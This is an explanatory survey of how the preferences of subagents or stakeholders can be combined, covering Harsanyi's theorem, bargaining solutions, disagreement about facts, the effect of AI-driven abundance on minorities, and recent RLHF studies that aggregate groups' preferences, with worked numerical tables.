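In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model a subagent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, such as the next word an AI writes. The subagent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They combine subagents by raising each one's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying the results for each outcome, and rescaling the products to add up to 1. A subagent benefits if its average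 utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

Suppose two subagents both give outcome C a probability of 90%. The first gives A 7% and B 3%, and the second gives A 3% and B 7%. With equal weights, the combined system gives C 90.8% and A and B 4.6% each. Both subagents' average utility rises from −0.386 to −0.381, because the system chooses their shared favourite more often. If the second subagent has a tenth of the weight, its average utility falls to −0.408, while the first still gains.

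Lee and colleagues proved that such mutual gains are impossible when there are only two outcomes or when the system averages the probabilities. They also found groups of subagents for which no positive weights benefit every member.

These theorems describe what would follow if a network contained subagents, but they are not evidence that it does. Almost any subagent can be combined with some second subagent to reproduce the network's output exactly. The model also has no growing resource, so predictions about growth have to come from the older theory of combining utilities.

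### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the central result in 1955. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state a version with three conditions:

- The combined system and every subagent rank lotteries by their expected utility.
- If every subagent likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the system. If at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the system does too.
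- For each subagent, there are two lotteries between which it has a preference and all the others are indifferent.

Under these conditions, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities plus a constant, with positive weights:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

The second condition requires the system to be indifferent whenever all the subagents are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. An even gamble between two outcomes gives each subagent a utility halfway between its utilities for those outcomes, and the same must hold for the system. A function that always preserves these halfway points is linear, and the second condition also makes its weights positive.

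A system that cares about equality in some other way can make choices that every subagent dislikes. Suppose its utility from an outcome is the lower of two subagents' utilities. It would choose 0.4 for each over a coin toss that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both subagents would prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses such failures to argue that an AI acting for many people should maximise a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, showed that a system's utility stays close to a weighted sum even if the system only comes close to satisfying the second condition.

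The theorem does not specify what the weights should be. It allows a subagent to have a weight of a half or one in a million. Karni and Weymark also recount Amartya Sen's objection, which Weymark later formalised, that expected utility theory describes how someone ranks gambles, so its numbers need not measure how much better off anyone is.

### All or nothing

Suppose two subagents divide S units of computing time, and each values every unit equally. If the weak subagent has weight w and receives x units, the weighted sum is

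wx + (1 − w)(S − x) = (1 − w)S + (2w − 1)x

When w is below one half, each unit given to the weak subagent lowers the sum, so it gets nothing. It gets everything when w is above one half, and at exactly one half every division gives the same sum. The table compares this case, where every unit has the same value, with two in which extra units are worth less.

| Weak subagent's weight | Its share, both utilities linear | Its share, both √x | Its share, both log x |
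|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 48% | 49% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 52% | 51% |

These shares are the same at every total. With linear utility, a subagent that has 49% of the weight gains nothing when the total rises from 100 to 1,000, but raising its weight to 51% would give it all 1,000. The Nash solution would give it a positive share at every total, because that solution maximizes the product of the gains, which is zero if either party gains nothing.

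### The choice of scale

When two subagents' utilities have different shapes, maximizing a weighted sum can stop one of them from gaining as the total grows, even if their weights are equal. Suppose the weak subagent has utility √x and the strong one has linear utility. The system gives resources to the weak subagent until its marginal utility falls to 1, which is the strong subagent's marginal utility. That happens at a quarter of a unit, however large the total grows. Writing the weak subagent's utility as 10√x describes the same preferences, but it now gets 25 units if the total is at least that large.

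| How the system combines the utilities | Weak subagent's units, total of 100 | Weak subagent's units, total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with utility √x | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum, with utility 10√x | 25 | 25 |
| Sum, with both utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | 25 | 250 |
| Nash solution | 33 | 333 |

The third row is relative utilitarianism, which gives each party's worst available outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1, then adds up the parties' utilities. Karni and Weymark derive it from Harsanyi's conditions and an impartiality axiom. The axiom requires the system to be indifferent between two lotteries when two parties have opposite preferences of equal strength on the 0-to-1 scale and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that treating this scale as comparable between parties is an ethical judgement.

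Rescaling helps the weak subagent here because the strong subagent's best outcome improves faster as the total grows, so each unit the strong one gets counts for less. Rescaling also favours a party that wants little, such as the earlier one that wanted only ten units.

But relative utilitarianism doesn't protect a subagent that others outnumber. Suppose two subagents want as many paperclips as possible and a third wants staples, all with linear utility. Using everything for paperclips gives a sum of 2, while using everything for staples gives 1, so the subagent that wants staples gets nothing, however much material there is. The Nash solution would give it a third of the material.

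Utilities can also be scaled by how they vary across the policies a system could follow. Stuart Armstrong describes work on this with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. One method gives every utility the same variance, and *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends it as the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say.

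Suppose there are ten policies, of which one satisfies only the first subagent and five others satisfy only the second. If each subagent's utility is scaled from 0 to 1, the two have equal claims. If the utilities are scaled to have equal variances, satisfying the first subagent counts for 3.3 and satisfying the second counts for 2, so the system chooses the policy that satisfies the first. Adding four redundant copies of that policy to the list makes the two claims equal again. Armstrong found that the 0-to-1 scale avoids this problem and has the best formal properties of the methods, although he had thought it the crudest. None of the methods removes the incentive to lie about one's utility.

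A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested rescaling utilities so that an extra dollar is worth the same to every goal, then noticed a problem for goals with logarithmic utility. When such a goal receives less money, each extra dollar adds more to its utility. Rescaling then lowers its weight, so it receives even less, and this repeats until the goal receives nothing.

### The slug and the galaxy

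Armstrong wanted the scale to reflect power. In *Gains from trade*, he imagines a slug that owns one leaf meeting the New Republic, which controls a galaxy. He argues that if both utilities ran from 0 to 1, the slug's wishes would take up a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production, which the Republic would never agree to.

His Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution sets each party's utility to 0 at the default, where each keeps what it has, and to 1 at the outcome the party would choose if it controlled all the other's decisions. That outcome can be better for the party than its ideal payoff in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because a party in full control need not leave the other its default. The parties then maximise the sum of these utilities.

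Suppose the galaxy's resources are worth a million leaves and both parties have linear utility. The Republic would gain one leaf by controlling the slug, so each leaf counts as 1 in its scaled utility. If the slug controlled the Republic, it would gain a million leaves, so each leaf counts as only a millionth in its own scaled utility. As a result, the slug loses even the leaf it had. Each leaf counts for less as the slug's potential gain grows, so if the galaxy became ten times richer, the slug's weight would fall to a tenth of what it was.

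Armstrong accepts that a party may lose from the deal. He argues that a party that doesn't know whom it will meet should expect to gain more from favourable deals than it loses from unfavourable ones. Critics replied that the utilities have a different scale in each meeting, so one cannot simply average them. Suppose Alice has 50 units and is equally likely to meet Carol, who has 51, or Dave, who has 1, and all have linear utility. She loses 50 units to Carol or gains 1 from Dave. Armstrong answered that his argument assumed complete ignorance about the other party, and that Alice would prefer another solution if she knew the odds.

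The programmer Wei Dai also objected that if two parties have linear utility and one has slightly more resources, that party takes everything. If Alice has 51 units and Carol has 49, Alice ends up with all 100. Another commenter pointed out that Alice might then refuse growth that would add to both their resources. If Alice gained 10 units and Carol gained 14, Carol would have 63 to Alice's 61 and would take all 124.

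Wei Dai also objected that the solution can favour a party with small wants. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one unit. Alice's utility is linear. Bob values his first unit at 1, the next 0.9 units at a rate of one ninth per unit, and anything beyond that at nothing. He can gain at most 0.1, so the solution multiplies his utility by ten. Each extra unit for Bob then counts slightly more than a unit for Alice, so he ends up with 1.9 units and she keeps 0.1.

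Armstrong accepted both calculations. He answered the first objection by saying that any rule that maximises a sum will usually choose one end of a straight line. He sees nothing wrong with that on average, since a party's utility already reflects its attitude to risk. He also expects most real goals to have diminishing returns, which would keep straight stretches short. He answered the second by saying that Bob has the advantage because his maximum gain is low. If Alice's utility instead jumped to 2 when she had 1.05 units, she would get 1.05 and Bob 0.95.

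These replies explain the results but don't make them attractive to a weak subagent with linear utility. They also suggest that a subagent could manipulate the bargaining and gain weight in the solution by appearing to care little about anything beyond its own resources. In a later post, Armstrong found that a weaker party can get as much as the rules allow by lying about its utility.

He also offers a variant limited to agreements that leave neither party below its default. The slug would keep its leaf, but if cooperation produced another 100 leaves and both parties had linear utility, all 100 would go to the Republic.

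### One combined goal or a coalition?

Ngo sees the all-or-nothing result as a reason to doubt that competent subagents would merge into a single utility maximiser. Even if their weights are exactly equal, a tiny incentive could move everything from one to the other. The subagents might want the merged system to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their original utilities cannot include that new value.

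Subagents could toss a coin to decide whose goal the system will pursue. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* describes one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples, each with a 30% chance of winning a fight for the universe. Both would prefer an even lottery to fighting. However, a utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to both of its possible outcomes. The two AIs could get around this by tossing the coin first and then building a maximiser for the winner, but the loser would then have an incentive to break the agreement.

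Ngo therefore proposes coalitional agency, in which subagents keep separate interests and bargain over how the system makes decisions. For example, each might control one type of decision, or one might divide a resource and let the other choose a part. He prefers procedures in which each subagent does best by being honest, because the system has to rely on subagents to report their utilities. He also thinks agreements about procedures work better in unforeseen situations.

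A commenter replied that subagents with truly linear utility would be happy with an all-or-nothing deal if they made it early enough. Suppose a batch of ingredients makes 100 cakes for one subagent and 110 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one that can make 110. If they split the ingredients equally, each can expect 52.5 cakes. If all the ingredients go to whichever can make more, each can expect 55. The commenter added that when returns diminish, a weighted sum with negotiated weights already leads to a reasonable split.

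Agreeing early can also help a weak subagent whose utility is concave. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 units. The weak subagent gets utility √x from x units, and the strong one has linear utility. They can apply the Nash solution once they know the total, or apply it in advance to their expected utilities. The table gives the weak subagent's units first.

| When they bargain | Total of 100 | Total of 1,000 | Weak subagent's average utility | Strong subagent's average utility |
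|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning the total | 33 and 67 | 333 and 667 | 12.0 | 367 |
| In advance | 100 and 0 | 232 and 768 | 12.6 | 384 |

Both subagents expect more from the early deal, which insures the weak one against a small total. In return, the weak subagent gains less as the total grows. Its amount rises from 100 to 232 units instead of from 33 to 333, and its share falls from 100% to 23%. The early deal is also equivalent to a weighted sum with fixed weights, as Harsanyi's theorem requires.

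Ngo answered that such deals reward subagents for misreporting their costs and for defecting once they know the outcome. Here the strong subagent would want to renegotiate if the total were 100, and the weak one if it were 1,000. Unforeseen growth is worse for the weak subagent. If the two set their weights by applying the Nash solution to a total of 100, the weak one gets 33 units, and it still gets 33 if the total then rises to 1,000 and the weights stay the same.

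### When subagents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties that build a machine together but have different beliefs. He proved that if a contract is Pareto optimal, with each party judging it by its own beliefs, it must shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicts the machine's observations.

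In an example from Critch and Russell's *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The robot can't produce this policy by applying fixed weights to their utilities after it sees the cake, because those weights would favour the same person whatever the colour.

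The weights shift because an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of what each party expects by its own estimate. An outcome that Alice thinks likely makes up a large part of her expected utility, so the robot gains more by pleasing her when it happens. After observations o, party j's utility counts in proportion to

wⱼ × Pⱼ(o)

where wⱼ is its starting weight and Pⱼ(o) is the probability it gave to those observations. If the parties share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

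This is dangerous for a poorly informed subagent. If Alice is right about the colours, Bob can expect only 3 from the bet, compared with 20 from always sharing. The losses also build up. Suppose two subagents start with equal weights and logarithmic utility, so their shares of the resource equal their current weights. The first gives each event that happens a probability of 80%, and the second gives it 60%. The second subagent's share falls from 50% to 43% after one event, 19% after five and 5% after ten. If the total grows from 100 to 1,000 units during those ten events, the second subagent's amount rises only from 50 to 53.

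The second subagent agrees to this because it expects to win the bets. It could protect itself by adopting the other's forecasts, since subagents with the same beliefs have nothing to bet on. Critch assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He suggests that if they didn't know each other's beliefs, a party with less information might give up some weight in return for the other's knowledge.

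Critch's result also doesn't determine the starting weights. He points out that ignoring one party completely is efficient too. A usable agreement would have to give each party at least what it could get alone, so each would have a reason to exaggerate that amount. If subagents can also threaten one another, the stronger may gain even more, as it does under the coco value.

### Protecting a weak subagent as resources grow

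The table compares five arrangements for a weak subagent with 30% of the influence, assuming both subagents have linear utility on the same scale.

| Arrangement | Weak subagent's units, total of 100 | Weak subagent's units, total of 1,000 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | 0 | 0 | No protection |
| Weighted sum with a guaranteed 10 units | 10 | 10 | No share of the growth |
| Lottery with a 30% chance of full control | 30 on average | 300 on average | A 70% chance of nothing |
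| Nash solution at each total, with a weight of 0.3 | 30 | 300 | Can miss gains from agreeing in advance |
| Direct control of 30% of the resources | 30 | 300 | Can miss gains from pooling resources |

The last two options are the safest for a subagent that always wants more. However, they miss gains the subagents could make by trading risks or pooling resources. The size of those gains varies, and in the earlier examples it was about 5% of each subagent's expected utility. A weighted sum captures them, but it protects the weak subagent only if that subagent's utility is curved and its weight suits the totals that occur.

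A guaranteed amount is enough for a subagent that wants little. If it needs only ten units, the guarantee takes up 10% of the resources when the total is 100 and 1% when it is 1,000. Ngo similarly says that someone who has become smarter and richer can usually keep promises to their past selves without giving up much. But the guarantee lasts only if the stronger subagents can't or won't cancel it. As the total grows, they have less reason to cancel it because it takes a smaller share, but they may also become more able to.

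## How would minority stakeholders fare if AI made resources abundant?

If AI made the world much richer, minorities with modest needs would have the best prospects, because others could meet those needs by giving up little. How well a minority that always wants more would fare would still depend on its bargaining position, when the parties agreed, and the rule that combined their preferences. Abundance can also weaken the motive to take what belongs to others, but only if people value resources in a particular way.

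### Does abundance weaken the motive to grab more?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the prospect of enormous growth reduces the incentive for conflict, even though parties still compete over how to divide any given total. He compares 50% growth with thousandfold growth, which he thinks AI might bring soon enough to affect today's decisions.

Suppose two parties each own half of all resources and have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of a party's resources is worth the same to it. If the total grows, taking 90% of it instead of 50% adds ln 1.8 = 0.59 to a party's utility, however large the total becomes. The gain from keeping an equal share rises with growth, from ln 1.5 = 0.41 if the total grows by half to ln 1,000 = 6.9 if it grows 1,000-fold. A party that tries to take more than half puts that gain at risk.

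If the total grows by a factor of k and a failed grab leaves the party with only what it started with, the highest chance of failure it would accept is

ln 1.8 / (ln k + ln 1.8)

| Growth in the total | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 71% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 47% |
| 100-fold | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 44% |

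With linear utility, the risk stays above 44% because the extra 40% of the total is always at least four ninths of the gain from a successful grab. Drexler's argument therefore doesn't apply to a party that values the thousandth unit as much as the first.

Drexler adds that conflict could destroy what the parties already have. If a party with logarithmic utility also lost nine tenths of its original resources when a grab failed, its acceptable risk would fall to 18% for 1.5-fold growth and 6% for 1,000-fold growth.

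A minority is protected only if it can make an attempt to take its share fail often enough. Suppose the stronger party owns 90% of the resources and could take 99%. With logarithmic utility, it would accept a 19% risk of failure if the total grew by half, but only a 1.4% risk if the total grew 1,000-fold. A minority with a 2% chance of defeating the attempt would therefore be safe with 1,000-fold growth, but no amount of growth would protect a minority that had no chance of defeating it.

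The argument also requires people to judge the future from their present position. Drexler notes that logarithmic utility gives the same value to a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, but most people who live on $100,000 would care far more about the first. He concludes that one fixed curve can't describe preferences over such a wide range, and that the parties must face effectively a single decision about the whole expansion.

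Gradual growth could therefore preserve the motive for conflict. A 1,000-fold expansion equals about 17 successive increases of 50%. If the parties started each step with equal shares and considered only that step, then at every step each would accept a 59% risk of missing its growth.

People who care about status are another exception. A party that cared only about its share of the total would lose nothing if the growth never came, so it would accept almost any risk to get 90%. Drexler replies that abundance at least allows everyone to live well despite large differences in wealth. He concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also believes that unequal parties can achieve stable defences, but leaves the argument for this to later work.

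In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) applied the Nash solution to a related model, in which agents with two different value systems can spend resources on each other's goals. The gains from cooperation shrink as each agent thinks the other value system is rarer, but they shrink more slowly with logarithmic utility than with square-root utility. When returns diminish quickly, agents may therefore still have a reason to cooperate with a rare group, though this model does not include a growing total.

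### Cheap and expensive moral views

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill similarly ask whether groups that disagree morally about what makes the future good could trade so that each gets most of what it wants. For example, a majority with ordinary moral views might use the Milky Way, while a minority that wants as much well-being as possible uses every other galaxy. Each group could then have a future close to the best it can imagine.

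Such deals work because the majority's view is easy to satisfy. Satisfying it takes a smaller fraction of the total as resources grow, as with the party that wants only ten units. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving such views a small share of future resources.

Two groups with linear views have less to offer each other. In one example, Annie and Bob both value worship but follow different deities, and no act of worship can serve both. Each could gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. If two linear groups want to use the same galaxies in different ways, each may end up with little more than it controlled before trading.

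Abundance may make linear views more common. Once people have satisfied the desires that take few resources, they will put most of the rest into whatever keeps giving them about as much value per extra unit. That could be helping others, but it could also be living for thousands of extra years or collecting galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that wealth alone makes people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The resources of a minority that relies on gifts may therefore grow much more slowly than the total. Majority rule is also a danger, because the majority could ban something that only the minority values, however abundant resources are.

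### Threats can undo the gains

Trade also gives groups a reason to threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources, and she can demand more if he cares more.

Suppose a minority controls 20 units and a majority controls 80, with no gains from trade. The majority could spend 2 units on something so offensive that the minority would give up 20 units to prevent it. Under the coco value, which rewards threats, this threat reduces the minority's payoff from 20 to 11. If all these amounts grow tenfold, the threat reduces the minority's payoff from 200 to 110, which is the same 45% loss.

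A group that wants very little for itself can still be vulnerable to threats if it cares without limit about harm to others. With growth, giving this group what it wants takes a smaller share of total resources, but the group's opponents also have more resources for threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that groups unwilling to make threats could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. If some threats are carried out, the harm could outweigh the gains from trade. They are unsure whether groups with different values would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or whether it would last.

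Treutlein also finds that when parties choose their threats, one of them can end up worse off than it would have been without a compromise, as happened to the hot-dog seller whose rival could wreck the cart.

### Bargaining before or after people are rich

A bargaining rule can give a party a very different share depending on when the parties apply it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who bargain now might get most of what they want from goods whose value to them falls quickly as they get more. Once they are rich and already have those goods, they may want as much as possible of everything else.

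Suppose the first party values its first 10 units at 1 each and later units at 0.01 each. The second party values every unit at 1, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The table shows the Nash bargaining solution.

| Total | First party's units | First party's share | First party's fraction of its maximum utility | Second party's fraction of its maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
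| 200 | 10 | 5% | 84% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 4,505 | 45% | 50% | 55% |

As the total grows from 20 to 1,010 units, the second party gets all the growth, for the same reason that the small firm, which needed one unit to survive, got only 1 unit out of 100. Above 1,010 units, the parties split each extra unit equally.

Both parties get most of what they could want when there are 200 units, but only about half when there are 10,000, because the first party now values the later units too.

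The first party's fallback also matters. Suppose the total is 1,000 and each party already owns 10 units, which it would keep if talks failed. Both then value additional units linearly, and the Nash solution gives each party 500. If the first party instead has to bargain for its first 10 units, it gets only those 10. A minority in this position would do better to secure its basic needs before negotiating over the rest. But a minority with linear utility would get 990 units instead of 500 if it negotiated while the others were still poor.

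An early agreement that covers future growth could be especially bad for the first party. If it accepted 10 units when the total was 1,000 and the total then rose to 10,000, it would have 4,495 fewer units than if it had waited. This assumes that the other party would still negotiate once the total had grown.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

A party that may soon lose its power has a stronger reason to agree early. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse considers agreements made before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work. In his main example, the United States and China compete for a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, and both countries have logarithmic utility.

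If each side has a 50% chance of winning, the contest is worth as much to each as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units. Both would much prefer an agreement that gave them 5,000 units each. The table shows what happens as the odds become less equal. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to make the deal as good as competing.

| Weak side's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Least the weak side would accept | Weak side's units under the Nash solution |
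|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 6,016 | 2.5 | 1,150 |
| 5% | 3,688 | 1.6 | 620 |
| 1% | 879 | 1.1 | 150 |

The Nash solution gives a weak side a share slightly larger than its chance of winning. The weak side still does far better by accepting that share than by competing, because it avoids a near-certain loss.

Moorhouse shows that the expected surplus shrinks if the sides wait for more information about who will win. The weak side generally has more to gain from an early agreement, while the strong side may prefer to wait. Suppose the weak side has a 10% chance of winning now, and new information is equally likely to raise this to 20% or reduce it to zero. If the sides wait and then apply the Nash solution, the weak side gets either about 2,150 units or 1. A party with logarithmic utility would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 46 units, whereas agreeing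 now would give it 1,150.

Waiting is worth only about 12 units more to the strong side than an immediate agreement. The weak side could offer those 12 units to settle immediately and still have far more than it could expect from waiting.

Early agreements can also insure a cautious party against a small total, as they did for the subagent with utility √x. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Bob would have 100 units if resources became abundant and 10 if they did not. He agrees to give up 30 units in the first case in return for 8 more in the second.

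### Keeping and revising early agreements

The weak side benefits from an agreement between great powers only if the strong side keeps it after gaining the upper hand. Moorhouse suggests that both sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by breaking the agreement a single time. They might also build AI systems that enforce its terms. He is unsure whether this would work, but more hopeful than not. One side might still develop a decisive technology in secret.

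People may also agree before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, Russia gave every citizen vouchers for shares in state property. Many people were struggling with high inflation and didn't understand the stock market, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. The first party in the 1,000-unit example could make the same mistake by selling its claim to future growth for ten units.

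To limit such losses, Moorhouse suggests letting people commit only a small part of their future resources, perhaps 10%. The parties could also let a future AI system cancel an agreement if it finds that the terms were clearly unwise when they were agreed, but not just because one side regrets losing a fair bet.

Another option is to make agreements temporary. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill proposes that major new institutions for governing superintelligent AI end unless their members renew them. His example is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements.

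But a temporary agreement may not protect a party that is losing power. If the sides first agreed at even odds and had to renegotiate when the weak side's chance of winning was 1%, the weak side's payoff under the Nash solution would fall from 5,000 units to about 150. Both sides might also race to improve their positions before the agreement expired. A permanent minimum combined with a temporary division of the rest would avoid some of this risk.

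### How AI training combines preferences

Developers already have to combine many people's preferences when they train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The developer then trains the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training one reward model on everyone's comparisons implicitly applies a rule for combining preferences.

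In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 56% of the time, but the other two groups' only 41% and 40% of the time, worse than guessing. Separate reward models raised these figures to 64%, 69% and 73%. The paper calls the first group the majority, but the simulation assigned 20 raters to each type, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of being outnumbered.

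Giving each group its own model can avoid the need to bargain, because one person can get a concise answer while another gets a detailed one. However, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that this fails when groups overlap, because a person may belong to several groups but can receive answers from only one model.

When everyone has to share a model, the developer can maximise the average reward or the reward of the worst-off group. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared these rules with an adaptive one that gives more weight to groups with low past rewards. They trained small models to rank answers to survey questions as people in different countries would. The table shows each model's score, from 0 to 1, for the country whose preferences it matched least well.

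| Model | Before reward training | Average reward | Worst-off group's reward | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |

With Llama, training on average reward raised the countries' average score from 0.461 to 0.526 but reduced the lowest score from 0.450 to 0.417, so at least one country scored worse than before. Adaptive weights raised both the average and the lowest score.

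Training on the worst-off group's reward did not always help that group. In another task, the models had to match the spread of opinions in each group. In three of the four tests with the two larger models, training on the worst-off group's reward gave that group slightly less than training on average reward did. Srewa and colleagues note that the method uses only the worst-off group's feedback at each step, which can stall learning. Their rewards came from a model's predictions of each group's opinions, so the results may not carry over to feedback from people.

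A small group can also be weak because the reward model has little data on it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested this with film reviews. The standard method learned a separate reward model for each group and then trained on the lowest reward. The paper's alternative also used everyone's data to learn what the groups had in common.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority's score, separate reward models | Minority's score, shared learning |
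|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |

With the true rewards, the minority would have scored 0.808. In the separate models, the error in a group's estimated reward shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of comparisons. More data should therefore help a small minority even if its percentage stays the same. On mathematics problems, shared learning helped minorities that supplied up to 10% of the data but did worse than separate models for those that supplied 15% or 20%.

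*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies welfare rules at an earlier stage, to decide whose feedback developers should collect. This could help a minority whose main problem is a lack of data.

Other researchers use Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards. *TriAlign* (2026) adopts it because maximising the average can favour majorities and groups that already score well. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes a case where a Nash outcome arises without anyone aiming for it. A model repeatedly retrains on outputs selected by groups with different tastes. If those tastes differ enough, each group's favoured outputs end up with a share equal to the group's weight in the selection, so a group with a weight of 10% gets 10% of the outputs.

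### What if better AI raises the achievable reward?

Gopinadh and colleagues changed how the reward model pooled preferences, Srewa and colleagues changed the pooling rule and the model, and Mukherjee and colleagues changed the minority's size. None of them varied the total reward achievable, so their results don't show how a minority would fare as AI became more useful.

The theory predicts large differences between the rules. Suppose 90 people want one style of answer and 10 want another. A shared model can mix the two styles in any proportion, and an answer is worth 1 to people who want its style and 0 to everyone else. The model then improves, making answers in one or both styles worth ten times as much. The table gives each minority member's average reward. It includes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies to fairness between groups in machine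 learning.

| Rule | Before | Both styles improve | Only the majority's style improves | Only the minority's style improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash welfare, everyone weighted equally | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky between the two groups | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Worst-off group's reward | 0.5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Under average reward, the minority gets nothing until an answer in its style is worth more than nine times as much as one in the majority's style, and then it gets every answer. Under Nash welfare, it always gets 10% of the answers and benefits only when those answers improve.

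The worst-off rule lets the minority benefit from any improvement, but only if the two groups' rewards are on a common scale. The rule can also be bad for the majority. If only the majority's style improves, the model gives 91% of its answers in the style that 10 of the 100 people want.
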